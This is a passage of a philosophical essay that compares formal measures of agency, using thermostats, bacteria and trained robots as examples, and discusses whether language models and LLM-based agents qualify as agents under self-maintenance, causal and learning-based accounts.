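ΔV is high for birds that store food. For rocks, it is close to zero, because moving them from field to field hardly affects how many crumble within a year. A hurricane also scores low, even though it keeps itself going by drawing energy from a warm sea. If we moved it to another stretch of warm sea under cool air, it would be in much the same condition an hour later.

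Not everything that a system knows helps it to survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent begins with exact information about where it is, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything in its own place or the next one, so it has to move only if the food is at one of the ends. All it needs to know is whether the food is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere in between:

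0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits

We could scramble the other 0.95 bits and the agent would survive just as well.

A bacterium stores very little information in advance and picks up more as it swims. A second version of the measure handles such cases by scrambling what the system senses along the way. An *E. coli* cell with scrambled sensing would run and tumble regardless of the sugar, so it would find less of it. A mutant that sensed sugar and swam away from it would get a negative score, because its information harms it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this as misrepresenting the world, though a cell can fail to get food without being wrong about the world.

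A thermostat scores close to zero over an hour, because scrambling its reading makes the room too hot but doesn't harm the thermostat. Over ten years, the score would rise, because people would throw out thermostats that kept getting the temperature wrong. This is a problem for the measure, since the thermostat does nothing to save itself. The measure handles the kitten better. The kitten stays warm because of its mother's information about it, and the measure covers only the kitten's information about its surroundings.

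A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the standard, but reply that low entropy is at least a standard that applies to any physical system, and that a system has to exist to achieve almost any other goal. But as they point out, a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure would not register one turning into the other. A jay that starved and froze solid might even have lower entropy than a living one.

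Another possible standard is the probability that the system stays within the states in which it can still maintain itself, but nobody can list those states even for *E. coli*. The result also depends on which standard we choose. If a robot vacuum cleaner loses its information about where the dock is, its battery goes flat but its parts stay in good order. It has lost very little if we measure by entropy, but everything if we count only a charged cleaner as surviving. We therefore have to decide what maintaining itself would involve before we can measure whether the cleaner does it.

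### Whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition tests for goal pursuit and does not consider whether the system maintains itself.

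Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It gets where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

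If it tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. If they instead keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that p = 0.25, the mouse should again try to go left, because it will probably slip to the right.

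A second check tests whether the mouse changes its behaviour because of the effects or for some unrelated reason. The experimenters make the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by putting it in a random square whatever it does. If the mouse adapts only for the sake of the results, it should no longer adapt when they move the cheese. A similar check separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring about the ice, so its position is only a means to getting the cheese.

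Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, so it fails the test. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning. The robot that learned to prefer the chest to the coin would have learned something else if the door had led elsewhere. Once training stops, the robot's policy is fixed, and the policy alone is generally not an agent. Butlin would still count the trained robot as an agent because of how it learned.

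The test gives an awkward result for anyone who thinks that a single bacterium is an agent. If the connection between an *E. coli* cell's motors and flagella were reversed, so that the signal for a run produced a tumble, the cell would tumble whenever things were getting better, and it would not learn to do otherwise. Its descendants might evolve a remedy. Like the thermostat, the cell fails the test alone and arguably passes together with the process that created it, which is natural selection.

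The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the diagram includes. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. In a detailed diagram of such a system, the test finds two agents, a critic that aims at accuracy and an actor that aims at high ratings. In a simpler diagram without the critic, it finds one agent, which aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate. They also note that if a diagram leaves out what an agent wants, the test will label a step toward it as the goal. If we left the cheese out of the mouse's diagram, the mouse would seem to want to be in the right-hand square.

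Another formal approach ignores how the system came about. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a world it cannot fully observe, and the machine as making good decisions based on those beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem of this kind. The condition is rather easy to meet. Even a machine that has no outputs, and so influences nothing, can be consistently interpreted as influencing the world, so a consistent interpretation is not enough to show that a system does anything.

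### A boundary that moves

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia try to quantify two of the 2009 conditions, individuality and interactional asymmetry, but not normativity. Barandiaran and colleagues first fix an agent's boundary and then list the conditions the agent can alter. Aguilera and colleagues object to this procedure and want to derive both from a single calculation.

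Some attempts to measure agency mathematically use integrated information, Φ, which comes from a theory of consciousness. Φ measures how much a system's present state constrains its past and future states beyond what its parts would do separately. To calculate it, we divide the system in two in the way that loses the least of this constraint, then measure the loss. If nothing is lost, Φ is zero and the two parts are separate systems.

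Their model has three units: a sensor (S), a motor (M) and an environment (E). Each has two states and switches between them partly at random. E influences S, S influences M, and M influences E. M also influences S, and the researchers vary the strength of this connection. When it is strong, S responds mainly to M and hardly at all to E, so the pair SM is more integrated than the whole system, SME. When it is weak, the whole system is more integrated. At a strength of about 1.1, which of the two is more integrated changes from moment to moment.

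Aguilera and colleagues interpret these changes as an agent connecting itself to its surroundings and disconnecting itself again. If ΔΦ is the Φ of SM minus the Φ of SME, their measure of agency is:

A = average size of ΔΦ − size of the average ΔΦ

If ΔΦ is always 0.1, A = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, because the boundary never moves. If ΔΦ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, its average absolute value is 0.1 but its average is 0, so A = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

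It is doubtful whether a moving boundary amounts to modulation. Barandiaran and colleagues require the change in the interaction to depend on the agent's state and not on the environment's, but in this model the boundary's position at any moment depends on the states of all three units, including E.

The researchers also used artificial evolution to produce agents of this kind that spend as much time as possible in whichever of two squares is lit. At each step, the light had a 1 in 32 chance of moving to the other square. They did this for 36 strengths of connection between agent and environment and looked at the 20 best agents for each. At most strengths, most of these agents had an A of zero. The exception was a strength of about 1, where the researchers speculate that the task was possible but the signal was so noisy that the agent had to do some filtering itself. A system can therefore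 be among the best at seeking light and still have an A of zero, so A does not measure goal pursuit. It does not measure self-maintenance either, since S and M would exist whatever they did.

A thermostat might score fairly well on this measure. Its strip senses the room's temperature, its switch controls the heating, and the heating changes the temperature. Many old thermostats also have the extra connection, a tiny heater beside the strip that warms it while the heating is on, so the heating goes off a little early. The formula allows such a device to score above zero.

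### Rules that change

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) divides systems into three classes. Class I systems have no memory, and their output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise. Class II systems transform their input more thoroughly and may have a memory, but the rule they follow never changes. In Class III systems, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done. Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them necessarily are.

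Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, which seems to be a mistake by their own formula. In Class I we can work backwards from the output to the input, but if all we know is that a thermostat is on, we can't tell whether the room is at 18 degrees or 12. They put "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use that phrase for any control that is either fully on or fully off. Thermostats don't count as agents in either case, since neither class can contain agents.

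*E. coli* is harder to classify. If we count the methyl groups on its receptors as part of its rule for responding to sugar, the rule changes and the cell belongs in Class III. If we count them as its memory, the rule stays the same and the cell belongs in Class II.

| Measure | What it tests | Thermostat | *E. coli* swimming towards sugar | Trained robot that has stopped learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
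| Semantic information | Self-maintenance | Near zero over an hour | High | Near zero |
| Causal test | Goal pursuit | Fails without its designers | Fails without natural selection | Fails without its training |
| Moving boundary | Changes in which part is most integrated | Could score above zero | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three classes | Memory and changing rules | Fails | Depends on the description | Fails |

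The disagreement about *E. coli* doesn't show that either of the first two measures is faulty. The cell's information helps keep it alive, and the cell would not adapt if its movements had different effects. A philosopher who wants to know whether the cell is an agent still has to decide which of these facts matters.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues argue that choices of this kind are unavoidable. They divide the 2009 definition into four properties by separating having goals from adapting to pursue them. They call a set of choices about how to apply all four a "frame", and argue that a system can have each property in one frame and lack it in another. A thermostat illustrates this.

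**Boundary.** "The thermostat" could mean the strip and its switch, those plus the boiler, or the whole system, including the householder who sets the dial. Only the system that includes the householder raises its own target when somebody in the house is ill. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of her or of her surroundings, depending on how she uses it.

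When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall is not the source of its own fall. In less obvious cases, the causal test can be used to identify the source of an action, but the result depends on which variables we include. For a thermostat, if we include only the temperature, the switch and the heater, nothing adapts to its own effects, so the test finds no agent. It does find one if we add the designers' decisions.

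We can say that a broken thermostat's goal is to keep setting the room to 20 degrees, just as we can say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. Pointless goals like these are also a mathematical problem for researchers who try to work out a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no behaviour is better than any other, so a reward of zero is consistent with whatever the system does. To exclude pointless goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring explanations that are simple or that help us predict the system.

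**Adaptivity.** The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if its rule has to change, because it always does the same thing at 17 degrees. Whether a rule has changed can depend on how we describe it. The bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* stops swimming towards an attractant that it can no longer metabolise. This is a change of rule if its rule was to swim towards that chemical, but not if its rule was to go where its energy production rises.

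Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary. Their examples show that we have to make choices, but not that all choices are equally good. If we open a window, a working thermostat turns the heating on, while the broken one doesn't change what it is doing. Anyone who says that both are trying to keep the room at 20 degrees has to explain why only one responds. We can reasonably prefer the frame that doesn't need this explanation.

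Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of our perspective and not of the system. This objection is too quick, because the same reasoning would make a train's speed a property of our perspective. However, physicists have a rule for converting a speed measured from the platform into one measured from another train, while Abel and colleagues have no such rule for judgments about agency. They also say they have not yet precisely defined a frame or formally proved their claim, so the comparison with physics is so far only an analogy.

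### Can an agent draw its own boundary?

On the self-maintenance account, a cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. This seems to contradict the claim that individuality depends on a frame. The thermostat can't settle the disagreement, because Barandiaran and colleagues already agree that people draw the boundaries of machines, so a living thing would be a better test.

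For most living things, the self-maintenance account has a good reply, which is that an observer may choose which cell to study but not where its membrane is. Similarly, a surveyor can choose which island to map and whether to draw its coast at high or low tide, but she can't draw the coast wherever she likes.

But the definition treats an agent as a network of processes that depend on one another, and such a network need not end at the cell's membrane. Many bacteria release enzymes that break down food outside the cell. The cell makes these enzymes and they help keep it going, so they appear to be part of the network even after they have drifted away. Aphids raise a different problem. Most of them rely on bacteria that live inside their cells and make nutrients missing from their diet, and these bacteria cannot live anywhere else. The aphid is a network of mutually dependent processes, and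 so is the aphid together with its bacteria. The definition gives no reason to count only one of them as the individual.

Neither side refutes the other. Abel and colleagues' examples do not show that two equally good frames lead to opposite conclusions about something like a bacterium, which they would need to show to refute the self-maintenance account. Defenders of the account could refute Abel and colleagues only by showing that the dependence between processes always picks out a single boundary, and the aphid suggests that it does not. They can still claim that the facts about a cell allow far fewer sensible boundaries than the facts about a thermostat.

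We could also use a measure to choose the boundary. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest trying every way of dividing the world into a system and its surroundings and keeping the one that gives the most semantic information. If we counted the buried acorns as part of the jay, for example, its memory of where they are would no longer be information about its surroundings. Its score would fall, so the method favours leaving the acorns outside the jay. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert have not decided whether to maximise the amount of semantic information, its value, or its value relative to the resources needed to acquire it, and these might produce different boundaries.

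### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has a statistical way of finding boundaries. Think of a submarine whose crew learn about the sea only through their instruments, and affect it only through the engines and rudder. If we already know what all of these are doing, further facts about the sea will not help us to guess what is happening in the control room. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket:

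p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

A Markov blanket looks like a mark of agency because we can calculate the boundary instead of drawing it ourselves, and because it divides naturally into a part for sensing and a part for acting. Friston's free-energy principle seems to provide goals as well. Free energy is, roughly, an upper limit on how improbable a system's sensations are for a system of its kind. Being on a riverbank gives a fish very improbable sensations, so a fish that keeps its free energy low will stay in the water. According to the principle, anything that keeps its blanket and stays within its usual range of states will behave as if it were predicting its sensations and acting to make the predictions come true.

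The word "anything" includes too much. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) say in *A Matter of Time* that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit a statistical description of this kind. Two pendulum clocks that affect each other only through a shared wooden beam may come to swing in time. Neither clock acts in order to stay in time, though we could say that each predicts the other. A digital thermostat also has a blanket, since its sensor and relay separate its chip from the room.

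Some of Friston's supporters accept this result for pendulums and reserve agency for systems that predict the results of their own actions. That restriction is sensible, but it makes prediction the test for agency instead of the blanket. A chess program, too, predicts the results of its moves. Blankets also depend on which variables we include. If the submarine's crew can feel the waves through the hull, the instruments and controls no longer separate them from the sea, and we have to add the hull to the blanket.

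López-Díaz and Gershenson, who call their view "computationally enactivist", treat Markov blankets as tools for modelling a system once we have other reasons to think it is an agent. They say we have to find out whether the system regenerates its own organisation and depends on doing so. An experiment, unlike a statistical pattern, can help us find this out. Stopping a clock's pendulum leaves the case and the beam unchanged, but stopping a cell's metabolism makes its membrane decay.

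A candle flame would pass this test too, but López-Díaz and Gershenson also require an agent to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They offer what they describe as a provisional list of measurable signs of this. However, machines may be able to anticipate events without regenerating anything, so a machine could meet only one of the two requirements.

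## Evidence from how language models work

Developers train language models to predict the next token of a text, so they are a clear example of machines that anticipate without regenerating anything. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue from how these models work that they are not agents. Their main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and which they test against the conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. They conclude that it fails the first two and partly fails the third.

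### From the prompt to the next token

GPT-3 processes a prompt in four stages:

1. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a list of 50,257.
2. The network turns each of these into a row of 12,288 numbers, which places the token near others that people use in similar ways. It adds a signal for the token's position, so that "the dog bit the man" differs from "the man bit the dog".
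3. The rows pass through 96 blocks, one after another. In each block, 96 "attention heads" work side by side, carrying information between tokens, for example from a verb to a subject much earlier in the sentence. A further network then transforms the result.
4. The output of the last block gives every token in the list a probability, and the software picks the next token.

The network's 175 billion numerical settings, or weights, determine what happens at each stage. Training sets the weights, and what people type later doesn't change them.

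The amount of calculation a language model does matters for John Searle's argument about the man in a room with a rulebook. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that summarising a short essay takes 350 trillion operations (175 billion for each of the 2,000 tokens in the essay and summary together). A person who did one every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 500 million years. This is a reason to distrust our intuitions about the man, because we imagine him looking things up in a book, though it doesn't show that he would understand Chinese if he lived long enough.

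### What counts as the system?

Before we can ask whether GPT-3 marks itself off from its surroundings, we need to know what counts as GPT-3. Barandiaran and Almendros find this hard to say. It could be the text the network is working on, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is calculating.

Other philosophers draw the boundary more widely. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a language agent as software that stores its goals in ordinary language and repeatedly calls a language model to pursue them, so the model is only one component of the agent. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier argues that a chatbot produces meaningful text only together with a person who writes the prompts and checks the results. She considers the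 chatbot a dependent part of a "collaborative agent" that includes the person.

| Candidate | Do its own outputs change it? | What keeps it going? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Not in ordinary use | Nothing has to |
| The hardware | Only the temporary contents of its memory | Electricity and technicians |
| The running text | Yes, each token adds to it | The network, until the text is complete |
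| The model with its loop, notes and stored goals | Yes | The loop, until the task ends or somebody stops it |
| The person and the chatbot | Yes | Mainly the person |

The weights are a poor candidate for the agent because they can serve thousands of unrelated conversations at once without changing. Van Lier's description fits chatbots, but it is harder to apply to a language model agent that works for hours while its user is asleep.

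The running text is more interesting because each token helps produce the next. But in a short reply the dependence goes only one way, since the first word would still be there if the reply broke off before the last. The 2009 definition requires each process to enable others as well as depend on them.

A long task comes closer to meeting this requirement. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (2,048 tokens for GPT-3). When a present-day agent approaches its limit, the software may have the model summarise the task and its progress, then discard the rest of the text. If the summary leaves out the goal, the agent stops pursuing it. The agent therefore keeps pursuing the goal only if the model includes it in each new summary, somewhat as Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated habits last only through repetition.

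Anyone who thinks such habits maintain themselves should probably take this case seriously too. One difference is that the pursuit of a goal normally ends when it succeeds, whereas a habit or a cell that succeeds continues. But salmon die after spawning, so this difference should not be relied on too heavily. If a self-maintaining system must also sustain the material it runs on, the only candidate in the table that passes is the one that includes a living person.

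### Norms without risk

Barandiaran and Almendros give two reasons for saying that language models have no norms of their own. The first is that people choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. But an agent can pursue a goal that somebody else chose, as the collie example showed. The loss function also plays no part once training is over, so it is misleading to say that a model in use is trying to reduce it.

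Their second reason is better. A living thing has to do certain things to keep from breaking down, and a language model does not. If a chatbot gives a useless answer, the user may be worse off, but the model's weights and hardware are unchanged.

They add evidence from how chatbots behave and how the network processes text. They say that GPT-3 has no internal state, only reacts to prompts, and never notices a mistake unless prompted. All three claims fit the systems of late 2026 less well than they fit GPT-3.

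### Three premises that have weakened

To see that a chatbot has no internal state, Barandiaran and Almendros suggest asking it to think of a number and keep it secret. GPT-3 had nowhere to store the number. It could reply that it had chosen one, but the network would not work out a number to suit the conversation until the user asked to hear it.

Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, often where the user does not see it. The model can write down a 7 and consult it later if the software keeps the working. Language model agents can also save notes in files and read them days later. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object that these agents remain stateless despite their external memory and tools. This is true of the network by itself, just as a person considered without her hippocampus would form few new memories. Whether it is true of the agent depends on whether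 the notes are part of the agent.

It is also unclear why memory should matter so much on the self-maintenance account. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions to himself. They say these help him regain the agency he lost. But even without his notes, Leonard could eat, drive a car and duck a punch. He would still be an agent by the 2009 definition, as is a bacterium whose memory goes back only a few seconds.

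The second premise is that a model is purely reactive. GPT-3 did nothing until a prompt arrived, whereas an AI agent can now work for hours after one instruction, and software can start it on a schedule. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss five additions that make a model more like an agent: extra memory, planning, reviewing its own output, tools, and interaction with other agents. They accept that these help the model escape its "downhill reactive nature", so they say it partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry.

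Today's agents meet that condition more clearly. Suppose a command fails because a program is missing, and the agent installs the program and tries again. The agent's stored text has led it to change the conditions under which its later commands will run, which is what the 2009 equation for modulation describes. But a thermostat can satisfy that equation too. An engineer can also stop almost any program from waiting for prompts by running it in an endless loop. A property this easy to add is unlikely to be what separates agents from everything else.

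For their third premise, Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a chatbot can often find an error in its last answer when asked, but never "realises" the mistake by itself. They take this as a sign that it has no norms of its own. But reasoning models now often stop partway through a calculation, reject an earlier step and redo it. Coding agents run tests that nobody mentioned and fix whatever fails. If a failed test counts as a prompt, so does the taste of soup that leads a cook to add salt.

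Models still overlook many of their own errors, but this isn't a reliable sign that a system has no norms. A sphex wasp rechecks her burrow every time someone moves her prey, without noticing that anything is wrong, yet she is an agent on the self-maintenance account.

New designs have not changed the other premises. People still make the chips and keep them running, and failing a task still doesn't change the model. So if the 2009 definition is right, Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion still holds. But it depends little on the details of attention heads and tokens, since the same reasoning applies to a spreadsheet program, which doesn't maintain itself either. Barandiaran and Almendros think a digital system might yet develop a new kind of agency, and say this would depend on how its processes were organised, not on its size.

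### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros think the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots" is unfair to both the models and parrots, since a parrot is an agent and much cleverer than a mimic. They propose "interlocutor automaton" instead. An automaton carries out complicated sequences of operations without supervision, but doesn't define its own identity or norms.

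They distinguish an operation, which somebody else defines, from an action, which the agent defines for itself. Adding up a restaurant bill is a task that either a till or a waiter can do, but the till performs an operation and the waiter performs an action.

A language model can be an "interlocutor" in two senses. It can take part in a conversation, and it can act as a go-between for a reader and an enormous quantity of human writing. They call it a "library-that-talks". The reader contributes to the conversation by treating the model as somebody, much as we sometimes rehearse an argument with an absent friend. In their view, the reader partly creates the conversational partner, though the words on the screen are real.

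This helps explain how text can seem purposeful even if nothing in the model has a purpose. Someone writing a cake recipe puts the steps in an order that will produce a cake. A model trained on recipes will reproduce that order without having that goal. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output "purpose-structured", and also "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable.

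They explain a model's intentionality in a similar way. Books about Lisbon, like maps of it, have only derived intentionality. A model's sentence about Lisbon gets its meaning from many such books, so its intentionality is derived at second hand. When the model writes out its reasoning and then uses it to produce an answer, the answer's intentionality is derived at third hand.

This is plausible for a chatbot that describes Lisbon, but less so for an agent repairing a program. Suppose the agent writes "the fault is in line 40", changes that line and finds that the test still fails. The words "line 40" get their meaning from how people use them. But the agent's next step depends on what happened to this file, which no human text records. If training has made some internal state of the network track faults in files, and has kept that state's effects because it tracks them, then on Dretske's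 theory the state is about those faults even if nobody interprets it that way. So whether all of a model's intentionality comes from human text depends on whether Dretske was right.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests that models trained to predict text learn to represent the beliefs and aims of the people who wrote it, because inferring what sort of person wrote a text makes it easier to predict. Andreas reviews evidence that models do this and that these representations influence what they write, in the same way that a speaker's intentions influence what she says. This doesn't yet make the model an agent, because it can represent a writer's aims without sharing them, as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone. But Andreas thinks such models can serve as parts of systems that do act intentionally.

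### Applying Butlin's criterion

For Butlin, agency depends on whether a model has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to, not on whether it maintains itself. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, does not teach a model to choose outputs for their effects. The network predicts the next word of an existing text, and its prediction, like AlexNet's labels, has no effect on the next input. Butlin notes that this is easy to overlook because when people later use the model to write, each word it produces does become part of its next input.

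He also considers translation programs that compare several complete sentences before choosing one. They look ahead, but he doesn't count them as agents, because they select a sentence for its probability, not for its effect on what they will receive next.

Chatbots are harder to judge. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning from people's ratings, the model writes a reply, receives a reward, and moves on to an unrelated prompt. If we count the whole reply as one output, this resembles learning which slot machine pays best, which Butlin doesn't think is enough for agency. If we count each token as an output, early tokens affect what later ones can be, and the model can learn to choose early tokens that lead to a well-rated reply. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, teaching slides on a paper Butlin published in 2024, he accepts chatbots as agents on the token-by-token view,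 with the reservation that their training covers single replies and not whole conversations.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) discussed reinforcement learning and language agents as separate lines of research that might lead to more robust agency. Developers have since combined them by rewarding models for completing multi-step tasks that involve tools.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair the same program. An attempt earns 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and only the first attempt succeeds. The average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training algorithm gives each attempt a score equal to its reward minus the average:

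successful attempt: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

each failed attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The algorithm then makes every output in the successful attempt a little more likely and every output in the others a little less likely. If the successful attempt began by opening a log file, which fixed nothing but revealed where the fault was, the model becomes more likely to open the log next time. Useless commands in the same attempt also become more likely, but over many tasks they should appear about as often in failures as in successes.

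Butlin discusses an older method, Monte Carlo control, in which a system also learns from the total reward that follows each action, without representing where the action leads. He says that learning this way is sufficient for agency. He also holds that a system remains an agent after it stops learning, so it does not matter that developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. His view therefore seems to imply that a model trained this way is an agent.

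### What is disputed about this verdict

Most of what a model can do may still come from pre-training, even after reinforcement learning. It may open a log file because reinforcement learning taught it to, or because the programmers whose writing it learned from usually do so. Butlin counts an output as an action only if the right kind of learning helps to explain it. The same model might therefore be acting at one moment and merely continuing a text at the next, and nobody can yet reliably tell which it is doing.

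Another difficulty comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek generated about 800,000 examples for this purpose, many of them showing step-by-step reasoning. A small model that learns only by imitating such examples is like Butlin's second robot, which copies the first. By the same reasoning, the large model is an agent and the small one is not, even if it solves the same problems in the same way. The history of a banknote matters because a bank will honour a real note but not an identical forgery. It is less clear what difference the small model's history makes.

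Butlin's later paper may avoid this problem. According to the slides, it defines an agent as something that can produce outputs explainable by its sensitivity to instrumental value. The clearest case is Reflexion, a program in which a language model reviews its failures and uses what it finds in later attempts. The model's weights stay the same, but the whole system learns which actions lead to which results. If a small distilled model can learn this way, it can be part of an agent however it was trained. This seems more sensible than judging by training alone, though it means that adding a few lines of software could turn a non-agent into an agent.

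People who accept that language model agents are agents also disagree about whether these systems want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most leading theories of mind, they have beliefs and desires. Butlin doubts it, and the slides illustrate his doubt with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, but he doesn't want to hear anything and sees no point in doing it. We would hesitate to say that he desires radios to be on. Butlin thinks that a desire has to play a part in practical reasoning and develop alongside a person's other desires, and that a goal a designer typed into a file doesn't develop that way.

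### A history of one's own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a definition that doesn't rule out machines from the start for not being alive or conscious. They begin with humans and the higher animals. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. In their model, what is up to an agent always depends on three things:

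- its accessible history, meaning what this individual has learned and achieved
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, including any new ones it learns
- its environment

The agent's actions then change all three. Agents also form new goals while pursuing their original ones. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, then starts trying to crack open objects it has never seen another monkey open.

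Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this model to two systems from 2023. The first is Coscientist, in which GPT-4 could search the web, read technical documents, run code and control laboratory equipment. When told to carry out a chemical reaction, it looked up the conditions, calculated the quantities and ran the experiment. It had a real environment, but its repertoire was fixed and it started over after each experiment, so it had no history.

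The second was a simulated town called Smallville, where a language model controlled each of 25 characters. Each character used a written record of its experiences to draw general conclusions and plan its day. When one of them set out to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others. Three of those invited more, and the characters who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their model inside the simulation. But the town was a closed world, where the programmers had already determined what each action could lead to.

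"Artificial Agency and Large Language Models" concluded in 2024 that language models were not agents yet. It suggested that a system with Coscientist's access to the world and Smallville's kind of memory might be one, especially if it could also write its own tools, and that such a system might exist by the time the paper came out. Language model agents can now act, keep memories and write their own tools in ordinary computer systems. An agent that keeps notes on a company's software may learn that one test often fails for no reason, write a script to detect this, and check for it first in future.

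It is debatable whether such an agent forms new goals or only finds new means to the goal its user gave it. The same question arises for the capuchin, because it is still looking for food. If the monkey's interest in cracking things open counts as a new goal, so should the agent's interest in unreliable tests. On this account, there is now a good case that some language model agents qualify, although many others begin every task with no history.

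Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also treat hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, as a sign that models were not agents. This seems wrong, because people with some kinds of brain damage sincerely describe events that never happened, and nobody concludes that they are no longer agents.

### What the inner workings can settle

Knowing how language models work can correct some factual mistakes. A chatbot does not go on thinking about a user between messages, because nothing runs on her behalf until she writes again. Some language model agents can use what they found out the day before. Training records could show whether a model meets Butlin's original condition, but companies publish few of them. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that OpenAI has said very little about how it built its models after GPT-3.

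A diagram of a language model's network does not show what the model has learned. Before training, GPT-3 had the same blocks and attention heads as afterwards, but it produced nonsense. Training changed the weights, and Barandiaran and Almendros concede that nobody fully understands what many parts of the trained network do. To investigate whether a model has learned to work out what would achieve a goal, or only to imitate people who do so, researchers can find an internal state that seems to represent a goal, alter it, and see whether the model's choices change to suit the altered goal. The results would be relevant to Butlin's question but not to whether the model maintains itself.

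Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world, as many philosophers of mind have held, it is difficult to deny that language models are agents. They reject that view of thinking, for reasons that are not based on evidence from GPT-3.

The disagreement extends to living things. Barandiaran and Almendros treat a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a standard example of an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms because a cell's reactions seem to depend on what kind of cell it is and not on what it has learned as an individual. Biologists can explain how *E. coli* swims at the level of individual proteins, and neither side disputes the explanation. An equally complete account of a language model would probably not bring them any closer to agreement.

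## Evidence from how AI agents behave

On the self-maintenance account, no behaviour can prove that a system is an agent, because a machine that doesn't sustain itself might behave just like an organism that does. On Dennett's view, there is nothing more to agency than patterns in behaviour. Both sides can still use what Wong calls the behavioural approach. A follower of Dennett needs to know whether assuming that a system has a goal predicts its behaviour better than a more mundane assumption, such as that it is copying human text. A self-maintenance theorist should expect a system with needs to behave differently when its needs change, as the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* does.

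### How hard does a model try?

A system that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it like this:

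goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

The models worked in text with a few imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading was likely to be several per cent too high or too low, so taking many readings gave a better estimate. To test how well each model could measure, the researchers separately asked it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the tower task.

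Two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 centimetres tall on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers of 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measurements allow.

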